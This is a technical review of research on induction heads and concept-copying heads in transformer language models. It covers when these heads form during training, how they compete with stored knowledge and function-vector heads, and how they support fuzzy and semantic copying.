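In the simplified model, each head reads a sum of a few known vectors. In a trained language model with 16 heads per layer, a head in layer 10 reads a normalized sum that includes the outputs of 144 earlier heads and nine feed-forward layers. Any of those heads, or any of the 9,216 chains of two heads in different layers, could have written the tag for the previous token. If the tag passed through a feed-forward layer, no product of matrices describes the path, because the layer is nonlinear.

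Early layers can also represent the current token in a different direction from its embedding. Suppose they write a new vector e(k) for token k, perpendicular to its embedding w_E(k), and a later head copies tokens by reading only e(k). The head copies perfectly, but its output-value product sends every w_E(k) to zero, so its recall score is no better than chance. The score can also overstate how well a head copies, because a matrix may copy w_E(k) perfectly while that embedding makes up only a small part of the head's input.

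One partial remedy is to replace w_E(k) with the head's average input at positions where the token is k. The recall score is then based on inputs the head actually receives, but it depends on the chosen texts, and averaging removes whatever varies with context. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) avoided the problem by defining induction heads by their behavior. On repeated random tokens, such a head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the output score of the token it attends to.

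Logit attribution measures the second property. It multiplies the head's output during the test by the output embeddings, then compares the positive contribution to the correct token with the contributions to other tokens in the text. This works in a deep model, but it misses any effect the head has on the prediction through later layers.

### How far each conclusion has direct support

The table separates claims about what a trained model contains or does from claims about how it learned to do so. The last row is not a result of the simplified model.

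| Conclusion | Kind of claim | Test in language models |
|---|---|---|
| An induction head can perform exact copying | what the model contains | direct for the behavior, weaker for the two-head mechanism |
| The matrices are sums of outer products of embeddings | what the model contains | none |
| The head forms suddenly | learning | direct |
| Global bigrams come before the induction head | learning | weaker form |
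| The output matrix learns before the key matrices | learning | none |
| Longer contexts slow the head's formation | learning | weaker form, with mixed results |
| Memorized answers weaken the training signal for copying | learning | weaker form |
| More varied data improves copying | learning | weaker form |
| Induction heads carry in-context learning generally | what the model does | direct, with conflicting results |

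The copying behavior is easy to find. In the eight small open models that *Reading Without a Reader* tested, each model's highest prefix-matching score was between 0.87 and 0.98, against about 0.01 by chance. The location of the heads depends on the model. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) found high scores scattered over many layers in the larger Pythia models, and concentrated in certain middle and late layers in Qwen2.5. It links this difference to the kind of attention each family uses, although the families also differ in other ways.

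High scores on the attention test don't show that a previous-token head supplies the tags, because the test measures only the head that does the matching. They also don't show whether the matrices store pairs as outer products.

### Sudden formation

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. They measured in-context learning as how much lower a model's loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, then stayed there. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve has a bump there. Neither change happened in one-layer models.

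The predictions changed as expected from copying. On the first paragraph of a Harry Potter book, the models became better at completing "Dursleys", which the text repeats. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier instances of "Mrs".

This result is a correlation, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture. They let each head mix the key of every token with the key of the token before it:

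k_j ← σ(α) k_j + (1 − σ(α)) k_(j−1),

where σ(α) is a learned number between 0 and 1. A head can then match on the previous token without help from an earlier layer. With this change, in-context learning appeared in one-layer models, and it appeared earlier in models with two or more layers. In terms of the simplified model, the change does the work of the previous-token head, so it supports the claim that this half of the circuit takes time to learn.

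Their strongest evidence comes from ablation, but only in small models. They rated the evidence for two claims, that induction heads contribute to in-context learning and that they account for most of it:

| Models | Some of it | Most of it |
|---|---|---|
| Small, attention only | strong, causal | strong, causal |
| Small, with feed-forward layers | strong, causal | medium, causal |
| Large | medium, correlational and mechanistic | medium, correlational |

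In a model without feed-forward layers, in-context learning must be essentially a sum of what the attention heads contribute, so removing heads gives a fairly complete account of it. Feed-forward layers complicate this because in-context learning can also come from their interactions with the attention layers. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, and only about 15 checkpoints to show that induction heads formed at the same time as in-context learning improved. They also point out that both changes could have a common cause, such as the model becoming able to combine its layers at all.

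Researchers have therefore directly observed induction heads forming suddenly in language models. The explanation that three interacting parts hold one another back rests on the clamping experiments in a two-layer model.

The same data provide a weaker test of whether models learn bigrams before they form induction heads. In the small models, the loss curve followed that of a one-layer model until the window in which induction heads formed. This is consistent with bigrams coming first, because a one-layer model can learn bigrams but showed no induction heads. But a one-layer model can also learn other statistics, and the comparison doesn't show when the bigram table was complete.

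### Predicting when induction heads form

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied what determines when induction heads form. Most of their runs used a GPT-2-style model with 50 million parameters, two layers and eight heads per layer. They also trained versions with 125 and 350 million parameters, each on one billion tokens of English web text, and included six public Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. To measure when the heads formed, they fitted three straight segments to the curve of the best prefix-matching score and took the emergence point to be where the flat first segment meets the steep second one.

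They varied the batch size (the number of sequences per update) from 4 to 512, and the context size (the length of each sequence) from 4 to 2,048. With larger batches, induction heads emerged after fewer updates, without a clear effect on how steeply the score then rose. With longer contexts, induction heads emerged earlier and the score rose more steeply. No induction heads formed with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer. Scores in those runs could still look high, because a head with so few tokens to attend to can score well by chance. At a context size of 4, a score had to reach 0.72 to count as above random.

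Across 35 models, the number of updates U before emergence followed the formula

U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 C^0.62),

where B is the batch size and C the context size. For B = 16 and C = 1,024 this gives about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. For Pythia, with B = 1,024 and C = 2,048, it gives about 390 updates and 820 million tokens. So a larger batch saves updates but costs tokens:

| Change | Updates before emergence | Tokens before emergence |
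|---|---|---|
| Double the batch size | 23% fewer | 55% more |
| Double the context size | 35% fewer | 30% more |

The number of parameters made no significant difference. Two further random seeds, on six of the configurations, gave similar emergence points.

Aoyama and colleagues report a correlation of 0.986 between the predicted and observed numbers of tokens. This somewhat overstates the formula's accuracy, because both numbers include the known product of batch size and context size. In a harder test, they cross-validated the formula by holding out a fifth of the models each time. It usually explained 80% to 90% of the variance in the held-out emergence points.

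These results conflict with the simplest reading of the theory on context length. In the theorem of Muşat and colleagues, doubling the number of item-label pairs makes the circuit take four times as long to form. In these results, doubling the context length cut the number of updates needed by about a third. But in language modeling, a longer context also brings more predictions per update and more repeated pairs. Aoyama and colleagues suggest that these two benefits outweigh the added difficulty of finding the right token among more candidates. They also discuss a possible delay with longer contexts at a batch size of 128. The result doesn't refute the theorem, but it shows that the quadratic law can't be used to predict when a language model will form induction heads.

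### How often and how reliably pairs repeat

Aoyama and colleagues separated the effect of repetition from that of context length by varying the share of training sequences that contained a repeated bigram while keeping batch and context size fixed. More repetition made the score rise more steeply but had no significant effect on when the rise began. In the theory of Musat and colleagues, repeats strengthen the gradient on the circuit, so one might also expect the circuit to form earlier. Aoyama and colleagues tested few configurations, so they could have missed a modest effect on timing.

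They then controlled repetition token by token, using two quantities:

- **Frequency** is P(A, B, …, A), the share of tokens that are the second A in such a pattern.
- **Reliability** is P(B | A, B, …, A), the chance that B follows again.

The researchers generated sequences of 64 tokens from the bigram statistics of real text, with a vocabulary of 10,000, and imposed the chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each sequence. They trained 60 models, one for each combination of frequency and reliability. Reliability mattered more than frequency. Induction heads formed with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, but not when the two values were swapped, although the data contained just as many completed repeats.

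The fitted boundary, where the best score reaches one half, is

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378).

Copying has to be right about 37% of the time if 10% of tokens give the model a chance to copy, and about 89% of the time if only 1% do. These figures come from one small model with a short context, so they are better evidence of the trade-off than of a threshold for other models.

A final experiment replaced the natural bigrams with nine artificial tables. The tables differed in the distribution of token frequencies, in whether the next token depends on the current one, and in whether tokens form categories with similar successors. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, induction heads formed only when all three properties resembled those of language, meaning that a few tokens were very common and many were rare, the next token depended on the current one, and tokens formed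 categories. When frequency and reliability were both 0.9, the distribution of token frequencies and the categories no longer mattered.

When the current token had no effect on the next one apart from the imposed repeats, the attention score never rose, even at 0.9 and 0.9. This is surprising, because a model without a useful bigram table can only use the repeats to predict the next token, and Muşat and colleagues' circuit formed on lists of random items. Other measures showed partial copying in some of these runs, so the models may have copied with an attention pattern that the prefix-matching score doesn't detect.

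### Stored knowledge and knowledge from the context

The simplified theory predicts that a model gets a weaker training signal for copying when it can answer from memory. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, tested a similar idea with whole facts instead of bigrams. They trained an eight-layer transformer on invented biographies of 50,000 people, each with a birth date, birth city, university and major. At intervals they asked it three kinds of question: about people from training, with no context; about new people described in the context; and about people from training whose details were different in the context.

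When each document described a person only once, the model learned to recall facts but not to read them from the context. When documents described each person twice in different words, it learned both, and learned to use the context first. It then followed the context nearly every time the context contradicted a stored fact, even though it gave the stored answer a probability of 0.998 when asked without context.

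A little inconsistency changed this. Kim and colleagues replaced 1% of the details in the earlier paragraph with wrong ones and left the later paragraph correct. As the model memorized the facts, it came to trust its memory over the context. But it also became worse at reading facts about *new* people, about whom it had nothing stored. A skewed distribution, in which the most common person appears 50,000 times as often as the rarest, prevented much of the damage:

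| Wrong details in the earlier paragraph | Accuracy on new people, all equally common in training | Accuracy on new people, skewed distribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 31.5% | 84.0% |
| 5% | 16.8% | 63.9% |
| 10% | 14.1% | 57.4% |

This agrees with the suppression factor of Musat and colleagues. If all people are equally common, the model eventually memorizes almost everyone, and few examples remain that it gets wrong when it relies on memory. If some people are rare, it keeps seeing such examples. However, the theory concerns how fast the circuit forms, while here an ability that had already formed faded. Kim and colleagues suggest that weight decay, which steadily shrinks unused weights, contributed. *Strategy Coopetition*, which studied a similar fading, found that a hybrid of in-context and stored strategies remains.

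Two apparent contradictions with the theory come from differences in the data. In the bigram task, the model learns the stored table before it learns to read from the context, while in the biographies it learns to read from the context first. The common bigrams are few and recur constantly, but each biographical fact is separate and comparatively rare, so it takes longer to memorize. The second difference is that unusual successors strengthen the circuit in the theory, because the context is right in those cases and memory is wrong. Inconsistency in the biographies weakened reliance on context because there the context was wrong and memory was right.

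Kim and colleagues found the same order in Pythia and OLMo, which were trained on ordinary web text, when they asked the models about countries and capitals. Early in training, the models followed a false capital in the prompt, and later they preferred the true one. At the end of pretraining, Pythia-6.9B gave the stored answer in 87% of conflicts and the prompt's answer in 5%. After fine-tuning on instructions, it gave the stored answer in 18% and the prompt's answer in 78%. The results of a conflict test on a chat model can therefore reflect its fine-tuning more than how pretraining balanced the two sources.

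Kim and colleagues found that as performance on new people fell, attention moved from the answer in the context to the person's name. This is compatible with a fading induction head, but they did not measure induction heads. Their experiment therefore tests the competition between memory and context directly, but it tests only a weaker form of the claim that the induction circuit is suppressed.

Evidence on variety is also indirect. *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022) reported that more varied images within each class increased in-context learning and reduced learning in the weights, but its models classified images. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) argues that informative context during training leads a language model to store less knowledge and rely more on the context. Neither paper tests Kawata and colleagues' theorem, which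 concerns varied distances between triggers.

### Induction heads against function-vector heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared this with a competing explanation based on function vectors. A function vector is a compact representation of a task that certain heads extract from the examples in a prompt. If the examples pair words with their opposites, adding the vector to the model's computation on another prompt can make the model give opposites.

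To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer showed the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average over intact prompts. The head's function-vector score is how much this replacement raises the model's score for the correct answer.

Yin and Steinhardt examined 12 models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama 2 families, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven of them, the top 2% of heads by induction score and the top 2% by function-vector score had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5% to 15%. Yet the function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, so removing the top 10% of heads by that score can also remove many of the best function-vector heads.

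Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by removing induction heads while keeping the top 2% of function-vector heads, and vice versa. They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. In models above one billion parameters, removing induction heads now reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still reduced accuracy considerably, and the gap between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two effects were similar.

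The result changed when in-context learning was measured as Olsson and colleagues had measured it, by the difference in loss between early and late tokens. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected that difference more than removing function-vector heads did, though less clearly as models grew. Much of the disagreement is therefore about what "in-context learning" means. Late tokens in ordinary text are often easier to predict because names and phrases recur, and exact copying helps predict these repetitions. However, a prompt with ten examples of a task usually requires an answer that none of the examples contains.

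*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024) reached the opposite conclusion. It removed the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and compared the damage with that from removing random heads in the same layers. This rules out the importance of those layers as the explanation, but it doesn't separate induction from the function-vector mechanism. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results partly to the overlap between induction heads and function-vector heads. Their explanation is less convincing for the top 1% than for the top 10%, since most function-vector heads rank lower for induction. The choice of tasks may also matter, because pattern matching is closer to what an induction head does.

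*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a role for both induction heads and function-vector heads. It tested an ordinary model, one that gained layers during training, and one that reuses its layers. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt performance on few-shot prompts more than removing induction heads did. But when 9% of heads were removed and the damage was measured across a text of 4,096 tokens, it largely leveled off for function-vector heads and kept growing with position for induction heads. In the grown and reused-layer models, removing induction heads eventually did more damage for late tokens.

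In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found strong induction heads by about step 1,000 of 143,000, but function-vector heads only from about step 16,000. Many of the function-vector heads had started with high induction scores, which later fell, while no head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction helps models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. These heads may also have kept the induction circuit and added a second function, which would lower their induction scores too. In either case, an account of how an induction head first forms doesn't describe what such a head does at the end of training.

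### Whether training follows the predicted order

None of these experiments tests whether the output matrix learns before the key matrices. Aoyama and colleagues found that attention and logit attribution rose at about the same time, but this can't show whether the output matrix learned first, because logit attribution depends on the head's actual output. While attention is still spread over 75 tokens, the correct token supplies only about 1/75 of that output, so logit attribution stays low even if the output matrix already copies perfectly.

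A better test would identify the heads that become induction heads, then go back to early checkpoints, force each head's attention onto the correct token, and measure how much that token's score rises. If this forced copying improves before the head's prefix-matching score does, the head learned in the predicted order. Pythia suits this test because Aoyama and colleagues found no other public model family with early enough checkpoints. OLMo's first checkpoint comes after four billion tokens, when the heads have probably already formed.

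The test should also cover the other heads in the same layers. Some may learn where to attend without first learning to copy, as heads apparently did in Han and Ghoshdastidar's four-head experiment, and an average over all the heads would hide them. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* gives another reason to look at heads individually. In Pythia-14M, the induction scores it compared mostly moved in one direction, but in Pythia-160M some heads became weaker while others became stronger.

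## Copying that is approximate or based on meaning

The simplified model copies only after an identical token, and it reproduces what it copies unchanged. Language models also reuse earlier text more loosely, in at least three ways:

| Behavior | Earlier text | Later text | What the model writes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy copying | "grey wolf" | "gray" | "wolf" |
| Copying a whole word | "waxwing", split into the tokens w, ax and wing | the phrase that came before "waxwing" | all three tokens, as one unit |
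| Semantic copying | "flocon", in a list of French words | the same place in a list of English translations | "flake" |

Elhage and colleagues described exact copying in 2021, in small attention-only models. A year later, Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models contain similar circuits, which complete patterns of the form

[A*][B*] … [A] → [B],

where A* is similar to A and B* is similar to B. The formula contains two approximations, and they involve different parts of a head. Treating "grey" as close enough to "gray" is a matter of matching, so it depends on the query-key product. Turning "flocon" into "flake" changes what the head writes, so it depends on the output-value product or on later layers.

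Olsson and colleagues first selected heads that copy random tokens exactly, then looked for more abstract behavior in those heads. This method can show that an exact copier also does other things, but it would miss a head that copies meaningful words and fails on random tokens.

### Finding heads that copy whole words

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, looked for such heads in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. They call heads that copy single tokens token induction heads, and heads that copy whole words concept induction heads. (They also use "fuzzy copying" for translation, which counts as semantic copying here.)

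Their test for a concept head works as follows, with "waxwing" as the word:

1. Write some random tokens followed by "waxwing", start a new line, then repeat the random tokens and add w.
2. Make a corrupted copy of this prompt by replacing everything on the first line with other random tokens. The model now has no reason to expect "waxwing".
3. Record one head's output in the original prompt at the last random token, just before the second w. Insert it at the same position in the corrupted prompt.
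4. Measure how much the probability of ax, the token after w, goes up.

The head's concept-copying score is the average increase over 1,024 names from CounterFact, a data set of factual statements. The test measures the name's second token because a head that passed on only the next token would help the model predict w, not ax. If ax becomes more likely, the head has probably carried information about the whole word. The token-copying score is computed the same way, but with random tokens in place of the name, and it measures the first random token.

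A head might also copy several tokens at once without treating them as a word. To check this, Feucht and colleagues measured the effect on the second random token. In every model, the largest effect was at most a third of the largest effect on names. Scores for token copying and concept copying were negatively correlated in three models and uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b, so the best token copiers are usually not the best concept copiers.

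Each head had a tiny effect on its own. In Llama-2-7b, the strongest concept head raised the probability of the second token by 0.0011 on average, about ten times the effect of the next strongest head. The scores are therefore more useful for ranking heads than for measuring how much one head contributes.

Feucht and colleagues found concept heads mostly in early and middle layers, and token heads more often in late ones. Part of this difference could come from the test. The inserted output sits one position before the prediction it must influence, so an attention head in a later layer must carry its effect forward. A head in the last layer would therefore always get a concept score of zero.

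Attention patterns give separate evidence for the distinction between token heads and concept heads. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", its token heads attended to "window" and its concept heads to "ane". Earlier studies had found that models tend to store information about a whole word at its last token. Across all the model's heads, the token-copying score correlated with attention to the next token (0.63), and the concept-copying score correlated with attention to the last token of a name (0.44). Some heads did both, and the third-strongest token head also attended to "ane".

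### What the model loses without each kind of head

Feucht and colleagues then tested what each set of heads does in a longer task. Each prompt listed ten numbered words and then counterparts for the first nine, and the model had to supply the tenth. Depending on the task, the counterpart was an English translation from one of five languages, a synonym, an antonym, a capitalized form or the same word again. In one version, the items were random strings of tokens. Each task had 1,024 prompts, and they counted an answer as correct if its first token was right. Where the two lists differed, they left out word pairs that begin with the same token.

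They ranked the heads by each score and replaced the outputs of the top k with their averages over 1,024 random documents. Llama-2-7b gave the clearest results:

| Task | Token heads removed | Concept heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | fails | unaffected |
| Copy English words | stays high | stays high |
| Change capitalization | stays high | stays high |
| Translate, or give a synonym or antonym | unaffected | accuracy drops |

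Each set serves as a control for the other, because removing the same number of heads from each damages different tasks. This is better evidence that the sets have separate functions than a comparison with random heads would be. English copying still works after either set is removed, presumably because the other set can do it. Removing both sets together would test this explanation.

Results in Llama-3-8b resembled those in Llama-2-7b, except that capitalization depended on both token heads and concept heads. In OLMo-2-7b, removing concept heads also damaged nonsense copying. In Pythia-6.9b, removing token heads also damaged translation, synonyms and antonyms. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the two functions may still be partly fused in Pythia because it was trained on only 0.3 trillion tokens, against at least 2 trillion for the others. But the amount of training can't be the whole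 explanation, because OLMo-2-7b was trained on 4 trillion tokens, twice as many as Llama-2-7b, and its two sets of heads also overlapped more.

The separation was also weaker for single-token words. This makes sense because the next token of such a word is also its last, so both kinds of head attend to the same place.

The ablations covered every position in the prompt, so a head that helps the model read the first list could look like a head that copies from it. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* avoided this problem in its own ablations by replacing outputs only at the last position.

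Without its 32 strongest token heads, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase. When asked to repeat a sentence containing "my comments to his lines", it wrote "my comments on his lines" and changed the order of later phrases. Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as an equivalent one-line expression. The other three models did not produce correct code, and OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b could not reproduce a simple list of words at all. These are single examples, but they show that a model can keep much of a text's meaning even when it loses the exact wording.

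### One meaning in several languages

If concept heads carry meanings, their outputs should still be useful when the model has to answer in another language. Feucht and colleagues gave Llama-2-7b two prompts, each with five example translations. The first asked the model to translate a word from Spanish into Italian, and the second asked it to translate a different word from Japanese into Chinese. When they inserted the concept heads' outputs from the first prompt into the second, the model translated the Spanish word into Chinese instead of the Japanese one.

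The effect was strongest with the top 80 heads, about 8% of the 1,024 in the model. Ablating 80 heads also gave the largest gap between translation and nonsense copying. Two other combinations of languages gave similar results, as did Llama-3-8b. The scoring was lenient, because an answer counted as correct if it contained an accepted translation or was contained in one.

Function-vector heads, which carry information about the task, had the opposite effect in some cases. Inserting their outputs from a French–English prompt into a German–Russian one changed the language of the answer to English but kept its meaning. The same method did not change Chinese answers to Italian. The roles also partly overlap, since the strongest concept head in both Llama models was also the strongest function-vector head.

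### Heads that raise related tokens

*Identifying Semantic Induction Heads to Understand In-Context Learning* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had already used a similar name for a different kind of head. It defines a semantic induction head as one that attends to a token and raises the score of a related token, for example attending to "pen" and making "writing" more likely. The definition does not require the current token to match anything earlier, so it includes the output half of an induction head but not the matching half.

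To measure this, they took cases where a head attended to the first token of a related pair at least 2.2 times as strongly as to any other. They converted the head's output into next-token probabilities p and kept only the amount by which each earlier token exceeded the average:

q_k = max(0, p_k − average of p over the earlier tokens).

The relation index is the related token's share of the sum of all q. Suppose the earlier tokens have probabilities of 5%, 3%, 1% and 1%, which average 2.5%. If the related token has the 3% probability, it exceeds the average by 0.5 points. The 5% token exceeds it by 2.5 points, so the total excess is 3 points and the index is 0.5/3, or about 0.17.

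Ren and colleagues applied this to InternLM2-1.8B, using 1,000 annotated scientific texts. For grammatical relations between subjects, verbs and objects, some heads had an index close to 0.3. When an arbitrary token replaced the related one, the index stayed below 0.1. They also tested seven semantic relations, such as "part of" and "used for", and found 5 to 15 heads for each.

The semantic tests replaced every named entity with a capital letter, so a head could not use stored knowledge about pens, for example, and had to get the relation from the surrounding sentence. The result is evidence that heads can use relations stated in the context, but it provides little evidence about fixed relations such as translation.

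Ren and colleagues also trained a 20-layer model and saved it every 200 steps. The model learned to give answers in the right format after about 1.6 billion tokens, and began to give correct answers on simple classification tasks after about 4 billion. The relation index of some heads rose from the start of training, while in others it began to rise around when the correct answers appeared. At about the same stage, the exact-copying scores of some heads began to fall. Ren and colleagues conclude that the heads whose relation index rose play a crucial role in in-context learning, but they did not remove any heads, so their evidence is only a correlation in time.

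### Training without a reward for exact copying

In OLMo-2-7b, some of the strongest concept heads had high token-copying scores earlier in training, which suggests that concept heads may develop from token-copying heads. Feucht and colleagues found no clear pattern like this in Pythia-6.9b.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* tested the dependence more directly by removing most of the training signal for exact copying. It trained one-billion-parameter models on ordinary text. For one of them, the loss excluded any token that completed an exact repeat of an earlier two-token sequence. These tokens made up 31.7% of the data.

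A stricter version also ignored approximate repeats. In the ordinary model, "National" with and without a leading space are different tokens whose embeddings have a cosine similarity of 0.84, so copying what followed one can still help predict what follows the other. The stricter version ignored a token if it and the token before it each had a cosine similarity above 0.3 with the corresponding token in an earlier pair. This is the pattern Olsson and colleagues describe, in which A* is similar to A and B* is similar to B. It covered 52.5% of the data, so approximate repeats are common enough to provide a substantial training signal of their own.

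| | Ordinary training | Exact repeats ignored | Similar repeats ignored too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in repeating random tokens, relative to the ordinary model | – | 66% lower | 89% lower |
| Word translation, eight tasks | 4.3% | 6.1% | 7.9% |
| Synonyms | 1.2% | 2.4% | 3.7% |
| All 34 tasks that require a new answer | 20.6% | 19.5% | 10.9% |
| The same tasks, with the answer kept out of the examples | 15.1% | 22.1% | 12.8% |

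Accuracy on translation and synonyms rose slightly when exact copying got worse, but it was so low that the models had barely learned these tasks. The last two rows show part of the reason the ordinary model does better on the full set. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples, and a model can score well by copying it.

Training on fewer tokens does not by itself explain the loss of copying. After 5,000 steps, accuracy at repeating random sequences was 93.7% for the ordinary model, 13.3% for the model that ignored exact repeats, and 93.5% for a model that ignored the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

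Only one of the 128 heads in that last model ever reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, compared with 12 in the ordinary model, yet concept heads still developed. Semantic copying can therefore develop without a strong set of exact-copying heads forming first, though weak ones remained and may have helped. The main comparison used one random seed, but two further seeds and a pair of 2.8-billion-parameter models showed similar trends.

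Feucht and Bau worked on both the earlier study and *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026), which extends it. The 2026 paper used the heads that Feucht and colleagues had identified in Llama-2-7b to study repeated items in sentences with "or". It found that these heads attend selectively to the repeated item, most strongly when the wording also matches. It used the earlier ranking of heads but did not repeat the experiments that produced it.

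### Fuzzy matching with similar embeddings

The simplified model can do fuzzy matching, and the only change needed is to replace its near-orthogonal embeddings with learned ones, which can be similar to each other. With near-orthogonal embeddings, "grey" and "gray" are as different as any other two tokens.

Suppose an induction head compares the current token with the token before each earlier position, and multiplies the cosine of their embeddings by 8 before the softmax. This factor is called the inverse temperature, and it plays the same role as the strength of a stored pair. The text contains "grey wolf" once, and the current token is "gray". Their cosine is 0.6, and 100 other positions follow tokens that have a cosine of 0 with "gray". The head then gives "wolf" a weight of

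e^(8 × 0.6) / (e^(8 × 0.6) + 100) = 121.5 / 221.5 ≈ 0.55.

If all the embeddings were orthogonal, the weight would be 1/101, or about 1%. Suppose also that full attention to "wolf" would add 8 points to its score. The similar embeddings then add about 4.4 points, which raises the probability of "wolf" from 1% to about 45%. With orthogonal embeddings, it would stay at about 1%.

Fuzzy matches are weaker than exact ones, and they fade faster as the text grows:

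| Best match in the text | Cosine | Weight among 100 unrelated tokens | Weight among 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical token | 1 | 97% | 75% |
| "National" with and without a space | 0.84 | 89% | 45% |
| The related token above | 0.6 | 55% | 11% |
| Just at the 0.3 threshold | 0.3 | 10% | 1% |
| Unrelated token | 0 | 1% | 0.1% |

Several weak matches can also outweigh a stronger one. At this inverse temperature, twelve tokens with a cosine similarity of 0.3 together receive more attention than one token with a cosine similarity of 0.6.

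A key matrix that stores its pairs as a plain sum of outer products would match even more loosely than this. Its stored entry for "grey" also responds to "gray", and so does the tag that the entry matches. The interference formula for two similar tokens gives an exact match a score of 1 + 0.6² = 1.36 and the related one a score of 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2. If the scores are rescaled so that the exact match scores 8 again, the related match scores about 7.1 and gets 92% of the weight among 100 unrelated tokens.

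A head can still distinguish tokens with similar embeddings, because the query-key product can give more weight to the direction in which "grey" and "gray" differ than to the direction they share. If that weight is four times as large, the match between the two spellings scores zero despite their cosine similarity of 0.6. How loosely the head matches therefore depends on the training data. If the two spellings usually have the same continuation, treating them as equivalent lowers the loss.

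All this concerns where the head attends, but the head still copies the token that followed the match, so it writes "wolf". If the output embeddings of "wolf" and "wolves" have a cosine similarity of 0.6, then adding 8 points to "wolf" also adds 4.8 to "wolves". "Wolf" keeps a lead of 3.2 points, which makes it about 25 times as likely as "wolves" unless another part of the model raises the score of "wolves". Similarity alone explains fuzzy copying but not translation.

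### Adding stored relations

To write "flake" after attending to "flocon", the model needs a relation between the two words. The theory of Musat and colleagues already contains one. Their association matrix C exchanges the embeddings of each pair of partners a and b:

C e_a = e_b and C e_b = e_a.

The 28 dimensions of their family include a direct prediction from the current token, which competes with the induction head. They also include a way to apply C to the token that the second head has fetched, which combines copying with stored knowledge. For example, if "flocon" and "flake" are partners, the head can attend to "flocon" and the output matrix then writes "flake".

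Similarly, the second head can look for the tag of the current token's partner, so "gray" could find the token that followed "grey" even if their embeddings were orthogonal. Once the model is extended with C, suitable weights therefore exist for both fuzzy matching and one-to-one translation. The directions for both stayed small in Musat and colleagues' runs, where the task did not reward them.

In the list task, an earlier list contains "2. flocon", and the later list has reached "2." again. The item number matches exactly, so the head can find the earlier item by ordinary induction, provided it matches more than the last token. Only the output has to change form, so success on this task is good evidence of semantic copying but doesn't test fuzzy matching.

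C is limited because it gives each token only one partner. The English word "flake" has synonyms and a translation in every other language. If a model added one matrix for French and another for German, the sum would write both translations with equal strength, and something else would have to choose between them.

Learned features offer a more economical solution. Suppose that each word's vector is the sum of a meaning vector and a language vector, divided by √2, and that all these component vectors have length one and are orthogonal. A concept head fetches the meaning of "flocon", and a function-vector head supplies "English". The scores are:

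| Candidate | From the meaning | From the language | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| flake | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| flocon | 0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
| dog | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| chien | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The right word ranks first, and stronger outputs would widen its lead. The model extracts meanings with one matrix that works for every word and language, and it stores no translation pairs. A table of pairs for 10,000 meanings in five languages would need 200,000 entries, counting each direction separately.

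The example also reproduces the main patching results. Replacing the meaning of "flocon" with another changes the output but keeps it in English, while replacing "English" with "French" preserves the meaning. Feucht and colleagues did not test whether the two contributions add up, so other mechanisms could produce the same results.

Some relations do not fit this additive scheme. For example, a model may have to copy "hot" and "cold" in one task and swap them in another. This is difficult for the same reason that a linear memory has difficulty separating true country-capital pairs from false ones. The model needs either a feed-forward layer or task information that switches on a different attention head.

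### Evidence from word arithmetic

The feature account requires heads to extract meaning from a vector that also contains other information. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, tested this in Llama-2-7b. They added up the output-value products of the 80 strongest concept heads and applied the resulting matrix to the model's internal vectors for words. They then checked analogies such as

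Athens − Greece + China = Beijing.

The correct word was the nearest neighbor in 80% of cases after this transformation, compared with 47% for the original vectors. The corresponding matrix for token heads worked better for changes in spelling, such as coding − code + dance = dancing. Both matrices kept their accuracy when Feucht, Wallace and Bau reduced them from 4,096 dimensions to 256.

These results fit the associative-memory interpretation well, because each output-value product is a linear map and the sum of 80 of them picks out a small set of useful directions. The analogies were less successful for comparatives, superlatives and adverbs, where the specialized heads gave no advantage over the sum of all heads in the model. Summing heads from different layers is a simplification, since each head normally acts on the vector at its own layer.

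*Provable In-Context Vector Arithmetic via Retrieving Task Concepts* (2025) builds a theory on the same idea. A transformer retrieves a vector for the task from its prompt and adds it to the vector of the query word to get the answer. A single vector then represents "capital of" for every country, whereas C would store each country-capital pair separately. But a vector added this way cannot represent opposites. If adding it to "possible" gives "impossible", adding it again should give "possible", so the vector would have to be zero. C can represent opposites because it exchanges the two words.

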